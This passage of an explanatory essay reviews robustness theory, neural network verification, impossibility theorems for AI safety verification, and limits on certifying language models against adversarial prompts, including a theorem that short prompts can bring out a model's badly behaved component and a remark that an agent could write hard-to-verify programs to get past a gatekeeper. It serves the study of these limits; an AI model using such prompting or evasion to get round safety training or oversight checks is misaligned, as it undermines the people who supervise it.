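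If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust by assigning each image to the nearest class. An image altered by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from any other. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, over three times the size of the usual attack. The constructed task has no such gap, because random noise makes its two classes overlap. Its attacker can also move each weak feature by the full distance between the class averages.

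This shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists for these images, but not how to train one. The classifier in the proof requires every possible image in each class. A new photograph of a dog may be just as far from all known photographs of dogs as from all known photographs of cats. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured only samples of images, so some classes could be closer together than the samples indicate.

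The networks they trained still traded accuracy for robustness. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 93.8% of test images correctly, but 0% under attack. Their most robust network classified 84.7% correctly, and 52.3% under attack. An otherwise similar network, trained without randomly switching off some of its units, withstood attacks on about 91% of its training images but only 48.6% of test images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images. On handwritten digits, robust training raised accuracy under attack from 86.0% to 98.7% and slightly raised ordinary accuracy too, so the conflict almost disappeared. These measurements used a single attack, but they suggest that the difficulty lies in learning to be both accurate and robust.

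Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved that this difficulty can be extreme. For any number of training examples, they construct a family of tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn, but there is no way to learn a robust one. For a million examples, each input has 26 features of +1 or −1, and a fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of their 67 million combinations. A 27th feature also gives the label, but its value is so small that an attacker can erase it. An ordinary classifier uses the 27th feature and is always right. A robust one has to learn the rule, but the training examples cover at most 1.5% of the combinations, and it can only guess on the rest. On average over the family, its robust accuracy is below 51%.

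Real images have more structure than an arbitrary rule, but Prach and Lampert still found that the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance on datasets such as CIFAR-10. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, a larger network likewise lost certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 until they added generated images. For images like these, robustness seems to require more data rather than a permanent loss of accuracy.

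### The law of robustness

Robustness may also demand more parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a network with p parameters and n training points in d dimensions, where the labels contain some random noise. They proved that if the network's average squared error on the training points is below the noise level, which means it has memorised some of the noise, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

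$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. The theorem also assumes that the parameters aren't enormous and that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value at almost all data points. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

The proof compares how hard the labels are to fit with how many functions the network can represent. Suppose the labels are random, half +1 and half −1. By isoperimetry, a given function with Lipschitz constant L can't equal +1 on a large share of inputs and −1 on another large share, so one of these sets has probability at most about e^(−d/L²). The chance that the function matches all n labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions,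 so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This is negligible unless p is at least nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least √(nd/p).

For a million training points in a thousand dimensions, nd is 10⁹. The table shows the certified radius for a score of 1 if the network attains the minimum constant.

| Parameters | Minimum Lipschitz constant (order of magnitude) | Certified radius |
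|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 32 | 0.03 |
| 10⁹ | 1 | 1 |

So the small network can fit the data but can't have a good certificate of this kind, while the large one might. This contradicts the expectation that guarantees are harder to obtain for larger networks.

But the law shows only that size is necessary for smoothness, not sufficient. A network with a billion parameters can still have a Lipschitz constant in the thousands, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues scaled to 2 billion parameters, has a constant of 1 because its designers built that in. A smooth fit can also be useless. Bubeck and Sellke show that their bound is nearly the best possible by describing a function with n(d+1) parameters that has a small bump at each training point and is zero elsewhere. It fits every label smoothly but returns zero for almost any new input.

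Bubeck and Sellke also give what they call a highly speculative estimate for ImageNet. They guess that its images effectively vary in about a hundredth as many dimensions as they have pixel values, and conclude that a good robust network would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks had 0.1 to 1 billion at the time. The estimate treats a classifier's ordinary error as noise. The law also doesn't apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which stopping early improved robustness.

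### Other data and unseen data

Real data need not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops that assumption and proves a weaker bound of order √(n/p) for any data in a bounded region. For a million points and a million parameters, the minimum constant falls from about 32 to about 1. The paper concludes that a model may need only about as many parameters as training points to fit some data robustly.

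They also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters. More training points in the same region lie closer together, and when two nearby points have different noisy labels, a function that fits both must change steeply between them. Past some point, more data therefore makes a smooth fit impossible.

This limit is weak in practice. For a million points in a thousand dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, and reaching 2 would take about 10³⁰¹ points. Wu and colleagues say that smooth fitting becomes impossible only when the number of points grows faster than exponentially with the dimension. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that extra images help. They also prove that some tasks need exponentially many examples before any method can learn a smooth function that works on new data.

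The law of robustness concerns the fit to training data, while a user needs correct answers on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that no function can have an average squared error below the noise level on new data. A network whose training error is below that level must therefore have a larger error on new data. When data are plentiful, a very smooth function must have similar errors on training data and new data, so a network with a large difference between them can't be very smooth.

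This argument gives the same n^(1/d) as before when applied to all functions with a given Lipschitz constant. When applied only to functions with a small error under attack, it gives a bound that also depends on the size of the alterations. Neither bound depends directly on the number of parameters. According to More and colleagues, that number enters the bound only with an extra assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry. They report no experiments, and their theorems don't show that a larger network will be more robust on new inputs.

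### Is bigger safer?

A more direct claim comes from Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*. They study in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In their mathematical model, each task is to predict a number from d inputs using a linear formula, and the prompt contains N solved examples. An attacker can shift the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to ρ. The expected error in the worst case is then at most

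$$\text{ordinary error} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Here m is the dimension of an attention head, one of the units in a language model's attention mechanism. From this they derive a safe radius, the largest shift that keeps the extra error within a chosen limit. The radius grows as √m, so quadrupling m would double it.

The theorem covers a model with a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out much of a real language model. Even for that model, the role of m is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues show that a fully trained model gives the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Those predictions depend on the examples, not on m, so two fully trained models with different values of m would give the same answers and be equally robust. The lemma meant to produce the factor √(d/m) doesn't contain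 m either. The factor comes from the proof's "scaling assumptions". Zhang and colleagues checked the derivation with the proof assistant Lean, but this confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

The bound also doesn't guarantee a safe radius that keeps growing as √m, because its third term doesn't shrink as m grows. With their value of ½ for C₂, 16 examples and an allowed extra error of 0.5, it can't guarantee a safe radius above 2, however large m is.

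They also tested 21 real language models with between 0.1 and 7 billion parameters. The models had to label texts as safe or unsafe after seeing a few labelled examples, some with the wrong label. The safe radius here is the largest share of wrong labels at which a model is still at least 70% accurate. The results for one family, Qwen2.5-Instruct, were:

| Parameters | Head dimension m | Layers | Safe radius, 4 examples | Safe radius, 8 examples |
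|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 64 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 28 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 billion | 128 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 28 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The 3-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one slightly with four examples and clearly with eight. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's extra layers. But in the Cerebras-GPT family, a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers had a smaller safe radius (0.20) than one with 590 million parameters and 12 layers (0.30). They take this as a sign that extra depth brings diminishing returns. The larger of the two Pythia models listed also did worse.

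A safe radius above 0.5 is also odd for a test of in-context learning, because a model that learns from mostly wrong labels should give mostly wrong answers. A model that stays accurate is probably ignoring the examples and using what it learned in earlier training, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the safe radius and accuracy on correctly labelled examples was 0.90. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, since a model that scores below 70% without any wrong labels can't have a positive safe radius. More competent models still seem to tolerate more wrongly labelled examples. But wrong labels are very different from the prompts people write to get past a model's safety training, and attacks on real models are better evidence about those prompts.

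### Bounds that tighten with scale

Another kind of theorem gives language models a guarantee that does become stronger with size. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives one for the main task in training a language model, predicting the next token. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model's loss on it is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

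They assume that developers balance model size and data to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation, which means about one parameter for every 20 tokens of training text. The bound depends on a complexity C, roughly the number of bits needed to store the model divided by the number of training tokens and converted to natural-logarithm units. With 3 bits per parameter, C is about 1/9 in their rounded example. The average loss on new tokens then exceeds the training loss by at most the sum of four terms:

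| Term | What it accounts for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C log V | The loss from guessing at random among V = 50,000 tokens, multiplied by C | 1.22 |
| Σ√C | How much the loss varies from token to token | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | Giving every token a small minimum probability, so that no single loss is unlimited | 0.47 |
| Quantisation gap | The extra loss from rounding the parameters to 3 bits | 0.10 |

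The total is about 1.8. Adding it to a training loss of about 2 gives a loose upper bound of about 3.8 for the loss on new tokens, well below the 10.8 for random guessing.

As models grow, the number of parameters per token stays the same, so that part of C doesn't change. But the loss varies less from token to token, and rounding the parameters does less damage. Larger models can therefore use fewer bits per parameter, which reduces C and with it the two largest terms. Finzi and colleagues tested this on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and found that the bound tightened predictably with scale. For this property, a larger model has a stronger guarantee, so not every guarantee weakens with size.

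However, the property is average prediction error, and a model can predict text well and still cause harm. If a text contains instructions for making a weapon, a model lowers its loss by predicting them accurately. An average also barely reflects rare failures. If a model's loss is 10 higher than it should be on one token in a million, the average rises by only 0.00001, far less than the 1.8 that the bound allows.

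The bound applies to a rounded and smoothed copy of the model, and only to new tokens that follow contexts from the training text. A user's prompt, especially one written to cause trouble, may be unlike any of those contexts. The bound also doesn't cover how a model behaves after safety training.

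## Are larger trained networks harder to verify?

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and tries to prove that no input in a given set breaks a given rule. It returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the rule), or no answer if it runs out of time. It doesn't require any information about how the network was trained, because a trained network computes its output by a fixed calculation.

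In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified small networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers as input, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and advises the aircraft to hold its course or turn. For example, they proved that a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. One rule of this kind covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. These ranges contain infinitely many situations, so testing cannot cover them all.

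### Two cases for every unit

The networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once a verifier knows which case applies to every ReLU, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Each aircraft network has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a solver that treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases may try every combination. Reluplex delays each choice until it is necessary. Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex could often ignore many of the ReLUs, which cut the search by a factor of ten or more. Earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

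Katz and colleagues also proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, here by running the network on the proposed input. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. No known method solves such problems in polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size, and whether one exists is the P versus NP question.

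The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let each variable be a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not c" becomes 1 − c, and the clause "a or b or c" becomes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$$

Each clause's result is 0 if all three of its values are 0, and 1 otherwise. The network adds up these results. With 4,000 clauses, the sum reaches 4,000 only if every clause is true, so a verifier that could always determine whether the sum can reach 4,000 would solve the puzzle.

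The inputs must also be kept from taking values between 0 and 1. The extra units that Katz and colleagues describe for this don't work as printed, because every value from 0 to 1 passes their test. A simple fix is to require ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), which is the distance from x to ½, to be at least ½. This leaves only 0 and 1.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, and the hard cases needn't be large or capable. A puzzle with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses fits into a network of 6,000 ReLUs that does nothing useful. A very large network is trivial to verify if its last layer multiplies everything by zero. More ReLUs allow more combinations, but the theorem doesn't show that a network becomes harder to verify by becoming better at its task.

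### Bounds that loosen with depth

Verifiers avoid most of the combinations by computing bounds. The simplest method finds the lowest and highest values each unit can take, then uses these ranges to compute ranges for the next layer. This is fast, but the ranges can become much too wide.

Suppose a network has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, so the possible inputs fill a square. Each layer rotates its input by 45°, and there are no ReLUs. After the first layer, the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original square. The method keeps only this box, including corners that the layer's outputs never reach, and applies the next rotation to the whole box.

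| Layers | True range of each value | Range from the box method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±1.41 | ±1.41 |
| 2 | ±1 | ±2 |
| 4 | ±1 | ±4 |
| 10 | ±1 | ±32 |

After ten layers, the computed range is 32 times too wide, although the real square has not grown. After 100 layers, it would be about 10¹⁵ times too wide.

This is a fault of the box method, not an unavoidable effect of depth. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants avoids it, since for the same network the product is exactly 1 at any depth. Writing each value as a linear formula in the original inputs also avoids it. After two layers, the first value is minus the second input, so its range is exactly from −1 to 1.

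ReLUs bring some of the looseness back. If a ReLU's input can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, the verifier has to enclose the ReLU's bent graph between straight lines. At input 0, the upper line allows an output of ½, though the true output is 0, and such errors build up from layer to layer.

When the bounds are too loose to prove the rule, the verifier splits the problem in two by handling the two cases of one ReLU separately, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the size of x, so it is at most 1 for inputs from −1 to 1. The box method allows each term to be 1, so it gives a limit of 2. If the verifier handles positive and negative x separately, one term is zero in each case and the limit drops to 1.

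A ReLU needs splitting only if its input could be on either side of zero. The difficulty therefore depends less on the total number of ReLUs than on how many need splitting, which varies with the training and the set of inputs the rule covers.

### What verifiers attempt in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest among 13 verifiers on 3,618 cases. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and got nothing if it ran out of time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting. Researchers proposed the test networks, and the entrants voted on which to include in the main part of the contest. The table shows some of these networks, with average time limits.

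| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Cases | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 1.7 minutes |
| Photograph classifier (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 1.7 minutes |
| Image generator | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 17 minutes |
| Photograph classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

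A tool could fail on many of these problems and still rank well. Even so, the scale has grown since 2017, when 300 ReLUs was a record.

Large language models are transformers, but the vision transformers in the table have at most 76,000 parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is about 13 million times as large. Two other groups of networks in the contest, one of them the image generators, include larger vision transformers, but those have only four or five inputs. Attention also adds a difficulty that ReLUs don't have, because it multiplies values that both depend on the input, and linear bounds on such products are loose.

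How hard a network is to verify depends on its number of inputs as well as its parameter count. The largest image generator has about 900 times as many parameters as the transformers with 3,072 inputs, but it has only five inputs. A verifier can divide a small input space into pieces and check each one. Halving the range of every input makes 32 pieces for five inputs and about 10⁹²⁵ for 3,072.

Some tools give weaker guarantees for larger networks. NNV, which came fifth, included a statistical method that handles large networks and inputs better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. With current methods, larger networks of a similar kind are generally harder to verify, and the strongest kind of proof becomes impractical first.

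More capable AI can also help with verification. Vibecheck, the verifier that came second, was developed over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An older verifier from the same university team, nnenum, came eleventh, but it ran without a graphics processor and entered only twelve benchmarks, so comparing the two ranks doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

### Theorems about every possible system

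Several authors say they have proved that no verification method can work, in which case better tools wouldn't help. The classical result is Rice's theorem, from 1953, which covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as never giving a forbidden answer. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. Its proof resembles Franco and Gershenson's argument about an agent that misbehaves only if some other program finishes.

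Yao's *The Alignment Trap* is one of several recent attempts to apply limits of this kind to AI. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) starts from the amount of information in a model's input and output. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) is about a gatekeeper that must approve or reject programs written by an AI agent.

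| Result | What the theorem states | Is capability a variable? |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | For every procedure, there is a program that it fails to judge correctly | No |
| Yao | For models that read m bits, verification is coNP-complete in the worst case | Only through an assumption that m grows with capability |
| Gumbau Mezquita | No procedure correctly and efficiently judges every system that is general and can rewrite itself | No, "general" is a threshold |
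| Hasan | Every formal theory has a limit on the complexity it can prove an input and output to have | No |
| Pérez-Acle | For every sound rulebook, there is a safe program that it doesn't approve | No |

Like Franco and Gershenson's theorem, Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. It also doesn't apply to a single run of an ordinary network, because the run always stops after a fixed number of steps.

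### The Alignment Trap

Yao comes closest to a theorem in which capability matters. For the main verification result, Yao takes a logical formula with m variables and builds a model that reads m bits and acts safely exactly when they make the formula true. The model is safe on every input only if the formula is always true. Deciding whether it is always true is coNP-complete, so a counterexample is quick to check, but there may be no quick way to show that none exists. The argument is sound and closely resembles the one Katz and colleagues made for networks.

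However, Yao proves it only for error tolerances below 2^−m, the error rate of a model that is unsafe on only one of its 2^m inputs. This bound is about one in a million for m = 20 and slightly below one in a billion for m = 30. Yao expects society to demand a tolerance of one in a billion for high-impact systems. The theorem doesn't apply to that tolerance once m reaches 30, yet Yao concludes that the tolerance falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system.

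A tolerance above zero also allows statistical tests. If a model handles about three billion randomly chosen inputs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a billion. The number of tests needed doesn't grow with m, though running that many may take a lot of computation, and the sample has to match the inputs the model will receive in use.

Yao gives another argument based on cryptography, in which a secret key determines the inputs on which a model behaves catastrophically. Yao claims that finding such an input would take exponential effort. But in Yao's construction about half of all inputs are catastrophic, so ten random tests would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one.

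The theorem that the required error must tend to zero assumes nearly everything it concludes. Its formal statement assumes only that society's tolerance for catastrophe keeps falling as capability grows, but a tolerance can fall forever without going below one in a million. The proof therefore also assumes that the tolerance tends to zero, and the conclusion follows almost immediately. In any case, the theorem is about how much safety people will demand and doesn't address whether anyone can prove it.

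Yao also claims that training for capability works against safety because the two gradients generally point in opposite directions. A gradient is the change in a network's parameters that would improve a score fastest. Yao offers only a short sketch instead of a proof, arguing that capability rewards broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions. This conflict may occur in some cases, but in experiments by Yang and colleagues, robust training on handwritten digits slightly raised ordinary accuracy.

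The claim that safe models have zero volume among all possible models is wrong as argued. Yao states that a model's safety margin changes continuously with its parameters. If so, any model whose margin is above the requirement is surrounded by a neighbourhood of models that also meet it, and a neighbourhood has positive volume. Yao's own experiment also suggests that the volume is positive. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple models, 186 (0.372%) met the safety threshold, whereas a set with zero volume should have yielded none. A further theorem, meant to extend such results to small but non-zero error rates, relies on the false assumption that every model meeting the looser error limit also meets the stricter one, when the reverse is true.

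### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can run any computation and modify itself without restriction. Given unlimited memory, a very simple program that edits its own code could meet this definition, so the theorem doesn't distinguish weak systems from strong ones. The classical theorems in the paper are correct, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a procedure can decide whether any fixed, finite system is safe, though perhaps only with an enormous amount of computation.

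Gumbau Mezquita's more original claim is a proof that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no procedure can decide for every program whether the next modification will switch it between safe and unsafe. The paper concludes from this that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it does.

That doesn't follow. Suppose a program counts as safe if it always answers and never answers 5, and each modification adds 1 to all its answers. Some safe programs then become unsafe, such as one that always answers 4, and no procedure can identify all of them in advance. But a program that always answers 6 will answer 7 after one modification, then 8, and so on. It never stops changing, yet a one-line proof establishes that it never becomes unsafe. This example meets all the conditions of the theorem.

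The same distinction applies when one AI system supervises another. Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding supervisors never helps, because any supervisor able to check a general system is itself general and so impossible to certify. This shows that no method certifies every possible supervisor, but it doesn't rule out a proof for a particular one, such as a simple program that only checks proofs.

### Complicated inputs and outputs

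Hasan's argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million repetitions of the same digit have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity.

Hasan considers a record x of one input, one output and the rule that the output must follow. The theorem is that a sound formal theory can't prove "x follows the rule and has complexity above n" once n is large enough. If it could, a short program could search all possible proofs for the first one of this kind and print its x. The program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes about log n bits. For large n, the program would be shorter than n bits, but x can't have complexity above n if a program that short prints it.

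Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all safe records above a certain complexity. The proof is correct, but it shows that the records' complexity is unprovable, not their safety. A million-digit random number that ends in 4 is a counterexample to Hasan's reasoning, because it is easy to prove even although it is very hard to prove random. Similarly, a program can check whether a car's chosen speed is below a limit, however complicated the street scene is.

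Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof to each output. But a fixed checker could accept only proofs that exist in its formal theory, so if the conclusion about verifiers were right, the recommendation would fail for many complex records.

### A gatekeeper for programs

Pérez-Acle's theorem has the most careful proof and the most modest claims. It concerns a gatekeeper who follows a rulebook and may approve a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For a rule such as "never take a forbidden action", running a program will eventually expose any violation, but no sound rulebook, meaning one that allows only safe programs, lets the gatekeeper approve every safe program.

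To prove this, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for an approval of itself and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't approve this program, because the program would then break the rule. So the program never finds an approval and never takes the forbidden action, which makes it safe but unapproved. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook, so even a short rulebook can't approve every short program that is safe.

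A time limit makes the question decidable, but answering it can still take a lot of computation. For any gatekeeper that always answers correctly, there is a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. The gatekeeper can be right only if its answer comes too late for the program to act on it within the limit, so it must spend nearly the whole time limit on that program. In the worst case, analyzing the code is therefore no faster than running it in a sandbox.

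Pérez-Acle also measured how often ordinary programs are hard to verify. Of 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions, 1.6% were unsafe, and test runs of 128 steps or more caught all of them. Among all 483,641 valid programs with up to four instructions, methods that never wrongly approve a program certified 98.2% as safe. Random programs are not much like the code that an AI agent writes, and an agent trying to get past a gatekeeper could deliberately write programs that are hard to verify. But the obstacle comes from particular programs, and Pérez-Acle says the theorem doesn't show that deployed agents fail.

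Some safe programs are hard to approve only because people don't yet know enough to prove them safe. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved or disproved it. A proof would certify the program, so a better mathematician, human or AI, could let a gatekeeper approve more programs.

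### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness alone does not imply that verification takes exponential time. Researchers based that claim on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a proof that the proof assistant Lean has checked, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic posted a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The "o(n)" in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n.

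Because 3-SAT puzzles translate into networks of about the same size, the hypothesis would have implied that verifying some networks takes time exponential in the number of ReLUs. That argument no longer holds, which removes one possible support for Yao's claims that proving safety becomes exponentially harder and that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe.

Gumbau Mezquita makes a related mistake, claiming that some rules have no verifier faster than exponential time if P differs from PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That assumption would rule out only polynomial-time verifiers. Many running times lie between polynomial and exponential, and the new algorithms for 3-SAT are in that range or better.

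The refutation doesn't make verification easy. Network verification is still NP-complete, and P versus NP is still open. An algorithm can take less than exponential time and still be too slow to use. For example, 2^(n/log₂ n) grows more slowly than any exponential of the form 2^(cn) with c > 0, but for a million variables it is still about 2^50,000. A faster method for 3-SAT also doesn't automatically give a faster verifier, because translating a network's arithmetic into logic can produce a formula with many more variables than the network has ReLUs.

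The undecidability theorems still hold, because they don't depend on the speed of computers or algorithms. Pérez-Acle's result about time limits also holds, because its proof assumes nothing about 3-SAT.

### Systems that come with a proof

The impossibility theorems rule out a procedure that can judge every system. The best reply is to build a system that is easy to verify, or to supply a proof along with it. Under the second approach, called proof-carrying code, the developer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the user runs a small, simple program that checks it. A more capable AI could look for longer and harder proofs without any change to the checker.

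Pérez-Acle shows that this is consistent with the theorem about rulebooks. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must approve and no unsafe one. The list may leave out other safe programs. Operating systems already do this with the eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside the core of the system and accepts only those it can prove safe.

The gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs, and a crude list may reject a larger share of them as systems grow. In one experiment, Pérez-Acle examined every possible model of a simple kind with three, four and five internal states. A list that admitted only models with no forbidden action anywhere accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but 47.3% of those with five, and it never accepted an unsafe model. Pérez-Acle attributes the rejections of safe models to the crude list, because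 an exact check is possible for models this small.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that an AI system that had to prove each action safe could not take safe actions whose proofs were too long, and that a system that changes itself would have to stop for a new check after every change. Both are real drawbacks that reduce what the system can do or how fast it can do it, but they don't weaken the guarantee for the actions it does take.

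When a verifier proves that a neural network obeys a rule by splitting the problem into cases, its record of the cases and their bounds can serve as a proof, but that record may be as long as the search was. Unless NP and coNP are the same class, which most researchers doubt, some safe networks have no short proof. A developer who wants a short proof therefore has to plan for it when designing the network, as Hu and colleagues did by giving LipNeXt layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Their 2-billion-parameter network was almost 15 times the size of the largest photograph classifier in the verification contest, and its certificate took a single run.

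## What can be proved about a language model's answers?

LipNeXt's certificate guarantees that a slight alteration to a photograph won't change the model's answer. This kind of guarantee is hard to extend to language models. A pixel's brightness can change by any tiny amount, but text can only change by whole tokens. Attackers also have no reason to keep their changes small. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that someone trying to get past a chatbot's safety training needn't hide the added text from human readers, and that this text can be longer than the request itself.

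People can also reword a request in endless ways, and two versions may have hardly a token in common. Certifying a much larger distance wouldn't solve this, because a few extra words can change what a prompt asks for. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that 20 added tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. A detector that classified every prompt within that distance the same way would therefore be wrong about some of them.

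There is also no agreed definition of a harmful answer, whereas an image has a correct label. Researchers usually use a program to classify answers as safe or harmful. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) calculated a lower bound on one model's chance of staying safe over five turns of conversation. The bound was 36% when a list of keywords determined what counted as unsafe, and 33% when a neural network did.

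*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) sets out how general undecidability results apply to language models too. But theorems that contain quantities that might change with capability are more useful for this question.

### A bad component that prompts can bring out

One such theorem comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, who call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. A language model gives every string of text a probability. Wolf and colleagues write this distribution as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

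$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha)P_{+}$$

Here α is the weight of the bad component before anyone types a prompt. A prompt s changes the weights in the way that evidence changes the odds in Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds of the bad component after } s = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_{-}(s)}{P_{+}(s)}$$

If the bad component is more likely than the good one to produce the text in the prompt, the bad component gains weight. The distinguishability β measures how fast this can happen. Each further sentence from the bad component gives, on average, at least β nats of evidence that the text came from that component, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

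The theorem assumes that β is above zero and that the bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt. Behaviour has a score from −1 to +1, and the bad component's expected score is never above some negative number γ. Then, for any ε above zero, some prompt of length

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

brings the whole model's expected score for its next sentence below γ + ε. The length is in sentences. However small α is, such a prompt exists unless α is exactly zero.

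| α | β (nats per sentence) | Sentences to reach even odds | Length in the theorem, with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 14 | 18 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 | 28 | 32 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2 | 14 | 16 |

Making the bad component a million times rarer only doubles the number of sentences needed to reach even odds, and doubling β cancels that increase. Greater capability could therefore raise or lower the number of sentences needed. Better training may lower α, but a model that understands its context better may respond to a prompt's cues sooner, which would raise β. The theorem doesn't determine which effect is larger.

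Wolf and colleagues found a hint that safety training has both effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety training, rewards a model for answers that people prefer. In their experiments with Llama 2 models, β was about five times as large for a model trained this way as for one without the training. If such training cut α from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million and raised β from 1 to 5, the prompt needed to reach even odds would shrink from 4.6 sentences to 3.7, even though the bad behaviour had become a million times rarer. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. They also had to substitute a copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly for the bad component. With this copy, they estimated that about three sentences would be enough to change the behaviour of the 13-billion-parameter chat model, which roughly matched the length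 at which its behaviour actually changed.

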